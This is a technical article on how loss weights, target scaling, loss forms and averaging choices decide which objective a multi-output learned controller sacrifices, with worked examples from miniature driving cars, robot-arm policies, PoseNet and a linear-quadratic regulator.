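# How loss weights decide which objective a multi-output learned controller sacrifices

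## Controllers with several outputs and the loss that trains them

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a machine's sensor readings and returns commands for its motors. Most machines need several commands at once. A car needs a steering angle and a speed, and a robot arm needs a position, an orientation and a command to open or close the gripper. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a single number called the loss. With several outputs, the designer has to combine their errors into that number, usually by multiplying each error by a fixed factor, called its loss weight, and adding the results. When the network cannot do well on every output, the weights determine which ones it does badly, even if the designer leaves them all at one.

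*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) describes a simple controller with two outputs, a network trained to drive a miniature vehicle with car-like (Ackermann) steering around a printed road mat of 3.2 by 2.8 metres. The network receives a camera image and one of three commands (follow the lane, turn left, turn right) and returns a steering angle and a speed. In the compact version, four blocks of image filters reduce the image to 96 numbers, and two further layers combine these with the command to produce both outputs. Nearly all of this version's 94,882 parameters are shared between steering and speed, and only the last layer has a separate row of parameters for each.

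Designers share parameters across outputs mainly to save computation. Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a driving system that needs 9.68 million parameters as three separate networks but 4.43 million as a single network, which also performs better overall. They also warn of a "seesaw phenomenon", in which improving one output degrades another.

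An output channel is one component, or one group of components, of a controller's output. The car has two channels. *Large Pre-Trained Models for Bimanual Manipulation in 3D* (2025) describes a two-arm robot with five channels per arm (translation, rotation, gripper state, a collision flag and the identity of the arm) and a loss that sums over all of them.

### The weighted sum

The car learns by imitation. In imitation learning, a human or another controller performs the task, a recorder stores what the expert observed and did, and training makes the network reproduce the recorded actions. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, spell out the assumption behind it: the expert succeeds at the task, and a controller that mimics the expert will succeed too. For the miniature car the expert was a person with a gamepad, and the loss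 compares the network's two outputs with that person's:

L = w_s (steering error)² + w_v (speed error)²

averaged over all recorded frames. The literature calls such a weighted sum linear scalarization, and it usually speaks of "tasks" where the car has output channels.

Couto and colleagues set the steering weight w_s to 1 and the speed weight w_v to at most 0.25, on the grounds that steering dominates the accuracy of route-following and that they cap the car's speed when it drives itself. The network makes ten decisions a second, so the car rolls 1.5 centimetres between decisions at the capped speed of 0.15 metres per second, and would roll 7 centimetres at its configured maximum of 0.7. A wrong speed does little harm under the cap but could do a good deal at the maximum, so the low weight on speed is reasonable for this car as capped and would need reconsidering if the cap were lifted.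 The published ablations vary the camera's field of view, the network and the training data, but not the loss weights, so the value of 0.25 is supported only by the argument above.

Other work uses the same formula with different errors and weights. Codevilla and colleagues used squared errors on steering and acceleration, with a multiplier on the acceleration term only. *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023) uses absolute errors and weights the two channels 0.5 each. The effective ratio in training also depends on the units and normalisation of each output, so a four-to-one weighting on paper may not be four to one in practice.

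### What the weights do in one training step

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of frames, computes the loss, and works out for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. These rates form the gradient, and the program moves the parameters a short way against it. Write θ for the shared parameters, g_s for the gradient of the squared steering error and g_v for that of the squared speed error. One step is then

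θ_new = θ − η (w_s g_s + w_v g_v)

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Each weight scales the pull of one output on parameters that both outputs need.

Changing one loss weight can reverse which output a training step improves. In a made-up example with one frame and one shared parameter, the predicted steering is 0.2 too high and the predicted speed is 0.4 too high. Raising the parameter by one unit raises steering by one unit and lowers speed by one unit. The gradient of a squared error is twice the error times the parameter's effect on the output, so g_s = 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 and g_v = 2 × 0.4 × (−1) = −0.8. With both weights at 1, the sum is −0.4, so the step raises the parameter, which improves speed and makes steering worse. With the same frame and errors but w_v at 0.25, the sum is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the step lowers the parameter, which improves steering and makes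 speed worse.

The last-layer parameters used only for the speed output never face this conflict. For them, w_v can change how fast they learn, but not in which direction. On the shared parameters, *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) identifies two problems: the gradients may oppose each other, as in the example, or one may be so much larger than the rest that it dominates the update. Weights can correct the second problem directly. They cannot remove the first, because scaling the losses does not change the angle between their gradients, as *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) points out. When the gradients oppose each other, the weights can only determine which objective the update favors.

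### Which error stays large

Multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with conflicting goals, has exact terms for the outcome. Suppose that training could turn the car's network into one of only four controllers. The errors below are invented, and the last two columns give the loss under equal weights and under the miniature car's weights.

| Controller | Mean squared steering error | Mean squared speed error | Loss with w_s = 1, w_v = 1 | Loss with w_s = 1, w_v = 0.25 | Status |
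|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 | **0.040** | Pareto optimal |
| B | 0.03 | 0.06 | **0.09** | 0.045 | Pareto optimal |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.105 | Pareto optimal |
| D | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.070 | dominated by B |

One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every error and strictly better on at least one. B beats D on both, so there is no reason to choose D if only these two errors matter. A controller that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, meaning that any improvement in one of its errors makes another worse. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the Pareto front as the set of error values that the Pareto optimal solutions achieve. The front here consists of three points, but for a real network with two conflicting errors it is typically a curve.

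The errors alone do not rank A, B and C. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, observe that comparing two such solutions requires a "pairwise importance of tasks", which is typically not available. A weighted sum imposes one anyway. Equal weights select B. The miniature car's weights select A, whose speed error is twice as large, because they give that error a weight of only a quarter. If w_s stays at 1, A has the lowest weighted sum when w_v is below one third, C when it is above 1.75, and B in between. In this sense, the weights are a priority rule that determines which error stays large when training cannot make both small. Peitz and Hotegni (2024), in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, class the weighted sum among the methods that put the decision before the optimisation. Much of the practical difficulty is that the designer fixes the priority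 before seeing which trade-offs the front contains.

A weighted sum also cannot select every Pareto-optimal controller. A fifth controller with a steering error of 0.06 and a speed error of 0.05 would be Pareto optimal, since none of the others dominates it. But no pair of weights would select it, because its loss is lower than B's only if w_v exceeds 3, and lower than C's only if w_v is below about 1.33. Chen and colleagues state that, in general, a weighted sum finds only solutions on the convex part of the Pareto front, and where the front bends the other way it finds only the end points.

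Gradient descent also does not guarantee a Pareto optimal result. Training can stop wherever the weighted gradients on the shared parameters cancel, where w_s g_s + w_v g_v = 0. Every Pareto optimal solution meets this condition for some set of weights, but Sener and Koltun note that the reverse may fail, so a trained network can satisfy it without being Pareto optimal. Where the gradients do cancel, the ratio of the weights gives the rate at which one error trades against the other. Peitz and Hotegni show that if the objectives do not conflict, the Pareto front collapses to a single point, which leaves no trade-off for the weights to set. A model with enough capacity for both outputs may come close to that case.

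Real networks show this effect. In the AutoScale experiments, Yang and colleagues trained one network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, to label every pixel by category, tell individual objects apart and estimate depth. A network trained only on category labels scored 66.73 on a measure of overlap with the correct labels. The joint network scored 54.16 with equal weights and 66.27 with the best of 20 other sets of weights. Sharing the network therefore lowered the score by less than half a point, while equal weighting lowered it by about twelve. The equal-weight network had the lower error at telling objects apart, 9.96 against 10.36, so neither joint network was better on every task. Equal weighting sacrificed category labelling in the sense that the same model could do much better on it with other weights.

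Loss weights work the same way in a perception model and in a model that also outputs a driving plan. *DrivePI* (2025) describes a single model that maps the occupied space around a car and the motion within it, answers questions in text and plans the car's path. The two mapping losses made up over 60 percent of the total loss. Raising their weights improved the maps but slightly worsened the planned path and the text answers.

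### Output channels and objectives

The people who use a driving controller care that the car stays in its lane, hits nothing and arrives. These objectives do not map one to one onto the output channels whose errors have been discussed so far. Staying in lane depends on speed as well as steering, since a car that enters a bend too fast has less time to correct. Comfort depends on how the commands change from moment to moment, which a frame-by-frame error does not measure. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the example of two planned paths that lie about equally far from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless hard braking.

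The larger gap opens when the controller starts to drive. During imitation learning it sees only situations that the expert got into, but in closed loop its own actions determine what it observes next. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes every scene a driver meets as the result of what the driver did before, including any errors. A slight drift from the lane centre produces a slightly unfamiliar image, which leads to a slightly worse command and more drift.

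A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the objective is safe. When Couto and colleagues trained their larger network on mixed real and simulated data, they chose among its saved versions by how well each drove in simulation, because the version with the lowest loss on held-out recordings was not the best driver. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured this mismatch on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The study scored 82 trained networks by their command error on 25 held-out demonstrations, averaged over the arm's six joints, and compared these scores with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. The type of network with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96 percent of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position, a failure that could not appear in the demonstrations because the demonstrator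 always moved.

Cowling acknowledges that the ranking is flawed because it scored different networks over different lengths of future motion, and errors grow with that length. The ranking also covers only one task in one laboratory. But *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) supports the finding. It compared eight driving methods and found no significant correlation between their distance from the expert's path and their closed-loop driving score (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43), though eight methods are too few to rule out a moderate link. A composite score that counts safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score on the same eight methods, which suggests that the problem is more what the path error measures than testing on recordings in itself.

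Command error can still be useful. For one of Cowling's networks, it predicted success well among the attempts in which the arm started to move (ρ = −0.81). But it measures how closely each channel copies the expert, so anyone setting loss weights should test the objectives separately.

Reinforcement learning uses the objectives directly in training. The controller acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and training changes the parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In driving, as Yang and colleagues describe, the reward often combines collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, comfort and progress. If the designer multiplies each component by a reward weight and adds the results, the weights set a priority among objectives, whereas the miniature car's w_s and w_v set a priority between channels.

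## Work out how much each output really counts

Besides the written weight, several other choices in a training script multiply a channel's error, and the channel's effective weight takes all of them into account. An audit can work it out, channel by channel, from the formula

contribution to the loss = w × r × f × ℓ(e / s)

where w is the written weight, e is a typical error in physical units and s is the number by which the script divides the target before training. The function ℓ is the form of the loss, for example the square. The factor r is the share that the channel receives when the script averages over dimensions, and f is the fraction of training examples that contribute an error. For squared errors the constants combine into an effective weight of w × r × f / s², which multiplies the square of the physical error.

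The contribution shows how much of the loss comes from a channel, but training follows the gradient. The audit should therefore also record the gradient at the output, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the network's prediction. It equals w × r × f × ℓ′(e / s), where ℓ′ is the slope of ℓ. The ratio between two channels' gradients can be very different from the ratio between their contributions.

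### Units and the scaling of targets

A full-size car's controller might predict steering in radians and speed in metres per second, with both weights at 1. If its typical errors are 0.05 rad (about 3 degrees) and 1 m/s, the squared errors are 0.0025 and 1, so speed contributes 400 times as much to the loss as steering. The gradients at the output are twice the errors, 0.1 and 2, so speed has 20 times the gradient. These ratios depend on the units. With speed in kilometres per hour, the same speed error would contribute 5,184 times as much to the loss as steering.

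Many scripts avoid this by normalising the targets, often by dividing each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the recorded values spread. If the standard deviations are 0.1 rad and 4 m/s, the errors become 0.5 and 0.25, and their squares 0.25 and 0.0625. Steering now contributes 4 times as much to the loss as speed and has twice the gradient, so the order of priority has reversed even though the written weights are the same.

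Normalisation also makes the effective weights depend on the data. If the designer adds motorway recordings and the standard deviation of speed doubles to 8 m/s, an error of 1 m/s counts a quarter as much as before. The choice of target also changes the effective weights. *From Foundation to Application* (2026), a study of robot policies, finds that joint positions relative to the current one have a much smaller spread than absolute positions. Dividing by that smaller spread makes an error of a given number of radians count for more.

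Other scripts scale each output by its permitted range. The controller in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026) sets six parameters of an artificial leg (stiffnesses, dampings and angles, each in its own unit). The software scales each parameter to between −1 and 1, using bounds set by motor limits and physiological feasibility. This keeps the gradients comparable but makes the bounds part of the weighting. Under a squared error, doubling one parameter's permitted range would cut the loss from a given physical error to a quarter.

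Couto and colleagues' miniature car also has outputs between −1 and 1, which the software converts to the limits of the actuators. If the loss uses the values before conversion, the weights of 1 and 0.25 apply to errors measured as fractions of each output's range. A speed error then has to be twice as large a fraction of its range as a steering error to add the same amount to the loss.

For a robot arm, the scaling sets how much an error in angle counts relative to an error in distance. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), one normalised unit stands for 0.05 m of movement or 0.5 rad of rotation. An equally weighted loss on those units would make an error of 1 cm count as much as one of 0.1 rad, or 5.7 degrees. A rotation of 0.1 rad moves a point 10 cm from the axis by 1 cm. This scaling therefore suits fingertips about 10 cm from the point that the controller positions,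 but it undercounts rotation for a robot that holds a longer tool.

The method of scaling also matters, because dividing by the full range between the smallest and largest recorded values lets a few extreme recordings compress all the others. *From Foundation to Application* compared three schemes on the same joint motions, and one of them compressed the targets much more than dividing by the standard deviation did. Some policies mix schemes. The humanoid robot controller in *ω-0* (2026) scales 64 numbers that encode whole-body motion by the standard deviation and two hand commands by the full range. An error of 0.1 is then a tenth of a standard deviation for the body and a tenth of a scaled unit for the hands, so the audit has to treat the two groups separately.

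### The form of the loss

With a squared error, the gradient shrinks as the error shrinks, so an output loses influence over the shared parameters as it improves. With an absolute error, the gradient stays the same size until the error reaches zero. In the normalised car example, changing from squared to absolute errors reduces the ratio of steering's loss to the other output's from four to two, and makes the two gradients at the output equal. The Huber loss is a compromise that is quadratic for errors below a threshold and linear for errors above it. Its threshold usually applies to normalised errors, so the scaling also determines which errors count as large.

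No form of the loss is best for every task. In *From Foundation to Application*, squared errors gave an average robot success rate of 55.0 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for absolute errors. Kendall and Cipolla (2017), in *Geometric loss functions for camera pose regression with deep learning*, found that absolute errors worked best for a network that estimates a camera's position and orientation. The Huber loss did worse because it reduced the influence of difficult examples too much. Changing the form also changes the balance between channels, so a designer who does this should repeat the audit.

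The loss for a gripper command is often cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct answer a low probability. A network that gives open and closed a probability of one half each has a cross-entropy of 0.69. One that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 percent has a cross-entropy of 4.6. Even a cross-entropy of 0.69 contributes eleven times as much as a normalised squared error of 0.0625, like that of the car's speed.

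An output's contribution to the loss can also mislead on its own because cross-entropy can stay above zero even when the prediction is perfect. If the recorded gripper is half closed and the network predicts exactly that, the cross-entropy is still 0.69. *Concertina* (2026) allows for partly closed grippers by subtracting the target's entropy, which is the part of the loss that no prediction could remove. This makes the minimum zero without changing the gradient, so the gripper's share of the logged loss would fall even though the training stayed the same.

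The form of the loss can also set a priority within one output. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a driving controller in braking situations where the recorded car either stops or carries on. A loss that penalises errors in both directions equally leads to a prediction between the two, and the car brakes late. The paper's remedy is a quantile loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other.

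### The number of dimensions in each group

A common command for a robot arm has seven dimensions: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. If the script averages the errors over all seven, the gripper gets 1/7 of the weight. If it first averages within translation, rotation and grip, and then averages the three results, the gripper gets 1/3. A gripper error then counts as much as errors of the same size on all three translation axes combined. Both methods can be described as "equal weights", so the audit has to establish which one the code uses.

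The difference grows when the hand is described in more detail. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T-WLA*, predict the motion of human and robot hands with 3 numbers for the wrist's translation, 3 for its rotation and 63 for the positions of the hand's joints. In a plain average over these 69 numbers, the joints would have 91 percent of the weight and the wrist's translation 4 percent. For the error term, Zhou and colleagues instead average within each group and weight the groups equally, so each translation number counts 21 times as much as each joint number. They also penalize large corrections during training, but average this penalty over all entries without grouping them, so it falls mainly on the joints.

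Redundant outputs also add weight to what they describe. *EgoForesight* (2026) describes a shared 130-dimensional format for data from many robots and from human hands. For each arm, the format has slots for seven joint positions, six numbers for the motion of the arm's end and one for the gripper. When a recording contains all 14 values, averaging the loss equally over them gives the gripper 1/14 of the weight, half its share in the seven-dimensional command. The joint positions and end motion, which describe the same arm movement, get the other 13/14.

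### Rare events and missing labels

An output may be easy to predict in most of the data and important in a small part of it. Suppose bends make up 5 percent of the car's recordings, and the network makes its steering errors of 0.05 rad only there, steering almost perfectly on straight road. The average normalised squared error for steering then falls from 0.25 to 0.0125. Speed, with an error of 1 m/s in every frame, stays at 0.0625, so it now contributes five times as much as steering and the order of priority reverses again.

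Grippers are a more extreme case. If a demonstration has 100 steps and the gripper closes once and opens once, a network that repeats the gripper's last state is right in 98 of them. The two steps where the gripper changes state have 2 percent of its 1/7 share, or about 0.3 percent of the total weight. Averaging by group raises this only to 0.7 percent.

Some designers correct for this by giving some moments more weight than others. *DAM-VLA* (2026) raises the weights on both arm movement and gripping around the moments when the gripper opens or closes, and lowers them for steps further in the future. *Beyond Planning* gives more weight to launches, stops, the start of emergency braking and hard steering. It also adjusts the weight on the acceleration and braking command according to the quality of the label. This weight is high when the car stands still, because its position and speed then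 reveal little about the command, and low in normal motion, because the recorded commands are less reliable. These weights belong in the audit even though they appear in the data loader or sampler rather than the loss formula.

When some labels are missing, the script needs a mask, a list of the entries that the loss should ignore. How much an output counts then depends on whether the script includes the masked entries when it averages the errors. If half of the car's frames lack a speed label and the script counts them as errors of zero, the speed term is half as large as it would be if the script averaged only over the labelled frames.

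*LabVLA* (2026) trained one policy for several robots and padded every command to 32 numbers, of which a single-arm robot typically uses 8. Early runs averaged the loss over all 32, which cut the loss and the gradient to a quarter without any warning. All eight active outputs shrank by the same factor, so their priorities relative to each other stayed the same, but the commands would have counted only a quarter as much against any other term in the loss. The developers now average only over active outputs, and they retest the robot in closed loop after every change of this kind.

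The order of averaging matters when some examples have more valid entries than others. T-WLA has a visual branch that plans 16 steps of motion and a second branch that corrects the remaining steps by touch. For the visual branch, Zhou and colleagues average all valid entries of a group together across the batch, so an example with 16 valid steps counts eight times as much as one with 2. For the second branch, they average within each example first, so the two examples count equally.

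### PoseNet and its beta

A well-documented attempt to find a weight between outputs in different units comes from computer vision. Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla (2015), in *PoseNet*, trained a network to work out from a single photograph where the camera was and which way it pointed. PoseNet is a pose estimator and not a controller, so its errors do not affect what it sees next. But it has two of the channels of a robot arm, position and orientation, and it computes both from the same shared layers. Its loss is

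L = ‖position error‖ + β ‖orientation error‖

where the bars denote the length of the error, without squaring. Position is in metres. Orientation is a quaternion, a set of four numbers that encodes a rotation and has a total length of 1.

Kendall and colleagues chose β by grid search, which means training a network for each candidate value and comparing the results. The best values were 120 to 750 for indoor scenes and 250 to 2,000 for outdoor scenes. Kendall and Cipolla later noted that each of these experiments could take days.

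β can be converted to physical units because, for small angles, the quaternion error is about half the angle in radians, or 0.0087 for one degree. With β at 120, an orientation error of one degree adds as much to the loss as a position error of about 1 m, in rooms only a few metres across. With β at 500, it adds as much as a position error of 4.4 m. Boittiaux, Marxer and colleagues (2022), in *Homography-Based Loss Function for Camera Pose Regression*, object that the distance between quaternions has no intuitive geometric meaning. They describe another system that measures position in centimetres and orientation in degrees and trains on whichever error is larger. This treats 1 cm as equivalent to one degree, which is as much a choice as β but easier for a reader to see.

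To show the effect of β, Kendall and colleagues trained networks with a range of values on one indoor scene, Chess, and plotted the accuracy of position and orientation. They concluded that the best value gave a more accurate estimate of the pose as a whole. As Boittiaux and colleagues illustrate, extreme values fail because the loss hardly changes with orientation when β is very low, or with position when β is very high.

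Networks trained on position alone or orientation alone did worse than the network trained on both, as did a joint network that split into two branches at an earlier layer. Kendall and colleagues suggest that each output needs information about the other, because a change in the image can come from the camera moving or turning. A weight that makes one output's loss nearly negligible can therefore also harm the output it is meant to favour. A later comparison on an outdoor scene, King's College, is consistent with this. With β fixed at 500, Kendall and Cipolla obtained median errors of 1.52 m and 1.19 degrees, while a network that learned its weights during training reached 0.99 m and 1.06 degrees.

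Kendall and colleagues also reported that the best β matched the ratio between the expected position error and the expected orientation error at the end of training, not at the beginning. With that value, both terms contribute equally once the network has learned. Using late errors is sound for any audit, since an untrained network's errors are a poor guide to which outputs will remain difficult.

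However, the rule does not fit the published test results as a formula. On Chess, the median errors were 0.32 m and 8.12 degrees. That angle is a quaternion error of about 0.07, so the ratio of position error to orientation error is 4.5, far below the indoor β range of 120 to 750. On King's College, errors of 1.92 m and 5.40 degrees give a ratio of 41, far below the outdoor range of 250 to 2,000. The ratio may have been closer to these ranges on the training images. The test results support only the weaker observation that outdoor scenes, with larger position errors, need a higher β. They also show that equal contributions need not be the best target, because even at the lowest indoor β of 120, the orientation term on Chess would be more than 25 times the position term.

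A single β also cannot suit every image. Kendall and Cipolla observed that the best value depended on the size and distance of the landmarks in the scene. When everything in view is far away, moving the camera by a metre hardly changes the image, but turning it by a degree still shifts the whole image. A robot arm that crosses open space and then inserts a plug has the same problem, because one weight has to cover both phases unless the designer makes it depend on the situation.

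### The weights in recent robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return robot commands. *4D-VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) give each group of outputs its own loss term. *Beyond Actions* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a policy called AFCE, while *VGAS* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) weights every dimension separately. The table lists the weights as written, along with those of T-WLA.

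| Policy | Written weights | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| 4D-VLA (Zhang and colleagues) | Translation 1, rotation 1, grip 1, direction of movement 1 | Robot commands |
| EgoVLA (Yang and colleagues) | Wrist translation 20, wrist rotation 5, hand joints 5 | Motion of human hands, then of robot hands |
| AFCE (Lin and colleagues) | Position 2, rotation 1, fingers 1, with the sum divided by 3 | Reconstruction of commands in the first training stage |
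| VGAS (Xu and colleagues) | [5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] for translation, rotation and grip | A distance used to train a scoring network |
| T-WLA (Zhou and colleagues) | 1 for each group | Planned and corrected hand motion |

4D-VLA gives translation and rotation equal weights in its loss, but its preprocessing multiplies translations by 15 and rotations by 5. Because the loss uses the length of each error without squaring it, this scaling gives translation three times the weight of rotation. If translations are in metres and rotations in radians, a translation error of 1 cm adds as much to the loss as a rotation error of 1.7 degrees. With equal weights, the scaling in *Taming VLAs* would make that 5.7 degrees, so the relative weight of translation and rotation differs by a factor of more than three between the two policies, though neither states it as a loss weight.

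Zhang and colleagues added the direction term because translations within one step are often small. It compares the directions of the predicted and recorded movements and ignores their lengths. If the arm should move 1 cm and the network predicts 1 cm at a right angle to that, the translation term is 0.21 and the direction term is 1.41. For a movement of 1 mm, the translation term drops to 0.02 while the direction term stays at 1.41, so the direction term dominates the training of small movements with a weight of only 1. It would also penalise the slightest predicted motion in a frame where the robot should stand still. The preprocessing largely avoids this problem by removing stationary frames, but this also leaves the policy with fewer examples of waiting.

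EgoVLA weights translation four times as heavily as rotation, but this ratio gives little idea of how much each contributes to the loss, because the weights apply to squared errors in different units and the rotation term compares all nine entries of a rotation matrix. After training on human videos, the network's average error in wrist position was about 8 cm. If the loss measures position in metres, an error of that size contributes 20 × 0.08², or 0.128. A rotation error of only 6.5 degrees contributes the same amount.

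In VGAS, a policy proposes several short sequences of commands and a second network, the critic, picks one. The weights are used in a distance that trains the critic to prefer proposals close to the expert's, and they do not affect the loss that trained the policy. For equal errors in all seven dimensions, translation accounts for 79 percent of this distance, rotation for 16 percent and the gripper for 5 percent. Gripper errors are seldom small, though. If the command runs from −1 for open to 1 for closed, a wrong choice has a squared error of 4, which adds as much to the weighted distance as an error of 0.9 on one axis of translation. The distance also averages over all steps of a sequence, usually 32, but the robot executes only the first 20, so more than a third of the weight goes to commands it never carries out.

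Lin and colleagues average each of AFCE's output groups separately so that, in their words, "its dimensionality does not set its effective weight". They also double the weight on position, which gives it half of the total and leaves rotation and fingers a quarter each. In the first stage of training, a separate term raises rotation's weight further. The second stage, which teaches the policy to predict from current images, drops both that term and the double weight on position, so an audit of the first stage alone would give the wrong priorities for the finished controller.

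The calculations so far leave out how strongly the shared parameters affect each output channel, which depends on the network's last layer. This factor can be large at the start of training. Kendall and colleagues found it important to give PoseNet's last layer larger initial parameters for the axes along which the scene was longer. The designer can measure the factor directly by computing the gradient of each weighted loss term with respect to the shared parameters over a few hundred batches and comparing the average sizes. When Lin and colleagues set the weight of the command error in AFCE's second stage, they similarly took into account the size of that error's gradient relative to that of the main loss.

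## What a ratio of weights says about trading one error for another

Once an audit has established the effective weights, their ratio gives how much one error must rise for another to fall by one unit at the solution that training reached. A designer can compare this trade-off rate with the one the machine's users would accept, and correct the weights if the two differ.

### The trade-off rate

Suppose training has minimised w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2, where L_1 and L_2 are two errors and w_1 and w_2 are their effective weights. At a minimum, a very small change in the network's parameters leaves the sum the same, so the changes in the two errors satisfy

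w_1 ΔL_1 + w_2 ΔL_2 = 0, or ΔL_2 = −(w_1 / w_2) ΔL_1

Lowering L_1 by one unit therefore raises L_2 by w_1/w_2 units. If L_2 rose by less, training could still reduce the weighted sum by lowering L_1 further, and if it rose by more, training could reduce the sum by letting L_1 rise. With the miniature car's weights of 1 for steering and 0.25 for speed, lowering the squared steering error by 0.001 raises the squared speed error by 0.004.

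The same ratio appears if the designer sets a target for one error and minimises the other. At a minimum under a constraint, the gradient of the cost plus a multiple of the gradient of the constraint must be zero (Murray, 2010, *Optimization-Based Control*). When training minimises L_2 with L_1 held at a fixed value, that multiple, called the Lagrange multiplier, equals w_1/w_2. Choosing a ratio of weights therefore amounts to choosing a target for L_1 without knowing its value.

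The rate is easier to judge in physical units than in squared errors. For root-mean-square errors e_1 and e_2, it becomes (w_1 e_1) / (w_2 e_2). The full-size car in the earlier example had weights of 1 and typical errors of 0.05 rad and 1 m/s, so its rate is 0.05 m/s per radian. If the car's network is on the Pareto front, reducing the steering error by 0.005 rad (about 0.3 degrees) would increase the speed error by only 0.25 mm/s. Almost anyone would accept that trade, so the steering weight is far too low.

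When changes are measured in percentages, the trade-off rate between the two errors equals the ratio of their contributions to the loss, w_1 L_1 / (w_2 L_2). With normalised targets, steering contributed four times as much as speed, so lowering the squared steering error by 1 percent would raise the squared speed error by 4 percent.

These figures hold only for small changes, and only if training has ended on a smooth part of the Pareto front that a weighted sum can reach. If training stopped early or got stuck, it may still be possible to reduce both errors at once, in which case the ratio of the weights is not the rate at which one error trades for the other.

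### An exact example

The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control engineering, and its simplest case can be solved by hand. The machine obeys linear equations, and the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands over time. Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, describes how the two terms conflict, since reducing the deviations takes large commands.

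Let x be the distance of a cart from its target and u the commanded velocity, so that dx/dt = u. The cart starts at x = 1, and the controller minimises the integral of q x² + r u² over all future time. Murray's notes include the theorem that the best controller for such a problem has the form u = −K x, with a constant gain K. The distance then shrinks as e^(−Kt), which gives

total squared state error = 1/(2K), total squared effort = K/2

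The cost is q/(2K) + rK/2. Setting its derivative with respect to K to zero gives K = √(q/r).

| q/r | Gain K | State error | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 | 50 |

For every gain, the product of state error and effort is 1/4, and no controller that brings the cart to its target can make it smaller. Any such controller makes the integral of x u equal to −1/2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product is at least the square of that integral. The curve "state error = 1/(4 × effort)" is therefore the Pareto front. Its slope is −1/(4 × effort²), which equals −1/K², or −r/q. A small reduction in effort therefore raises state error by r/q times as much, as the general rule predicts.

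The example also shows that a ratio gives little information on its own. In this problem, a hundredfold change in q/r changes each error only tenfold, so halving the state error requires quadrupling the ratio. The ratio also gives the rate of exchange between state error and effort only for small changes. At a ratio of 1, applying that rate to a cut in state error from 0.5 to 0.25 predicts that effort will rise by 0.25, but it actually rises by 0.5 because the front is curved.

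Equal contributions to the cost also do not indicate equal priority. At a ratio of 100, with r = 1, the state term contributes 100 × 0.05 = 5 and the effort term also contributes 5. The two terms are equal at every other ratio too, even though the state error is ten times as large at a ratio of 1 as at a ratio of 100.

The ratio of weights fixes the slope of the front at the solution but not the size of the errors. If the motor is half as effective, so that dx/dt = 0.5u, a ratio of 1 still gives a trade-off rate of 1, but both totals double from 0.5 to 1. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) discusses a related case, an actuator with damage of unknown extent. An engineer who knew of the damage would raise the penalty on using that actuator, so the right weights depend on the machine as well as on the engineer's preferences.

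### Starting from acceptable errors

It is easier to say how large an error you would tolerate than how many squared radians you would give up for a squared metre per second. Bryson's rule turns those tolerances into weights. As Murray relates, Bryson and Ho suggested weighting each squared quantity by the inverse square of its largest acceptable value, then adjusting the weights by trial and error. Before any adjustment, each weighted term equals 1 when its quantity reaches its limit, whatever the units.

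In the cart example, suppose the largest acceptable distance is 1 and the largest acceptable command is 10. The rule gives q = 1 and r = 0.01, so K = 10. The first command is then −10, exactly at the limit.

For a learned controller, the rule should set the effective weights, not the weights written in the script. If the script divides each target by s and the tolerance is m, the written weight should be (s/m)², provided the outputs are averaged the same way and labelled equally often. With standard deviations of 0.1 rad for steering and 4 m/s for speed, and tolerances of 0.1 rad and 2 m/s, the written weights are 1 for steering and 4 for speed. Equal weights on the normalised targets would imply a speed tolerance of 4 m/s.

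The rule treats every quantity at its limit as equally bad, which is seldom true if one limit protects comfort and another prevents a collision. Under the rule, the badness of an error also grows with its square and adds up over time, so a deviation at a tenth of the limit for 100 seconds counts as much as a deviation at the limit for one second. This suits wear or energy use better than collisions, where the concern is a single large error.

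The resulting controller can also exceed the limits used in the rule. Suppose the cart is unstable and drifts away from its target, with dx/dt = 5x + u. The same tolerances still give a ratio of 100, but the best gain is now 5 + √125, or about 16.2, so the first command exceeds its limit by 62 percent. Hespanha says the rule usually gives good results but is often only the start of an iterative design.

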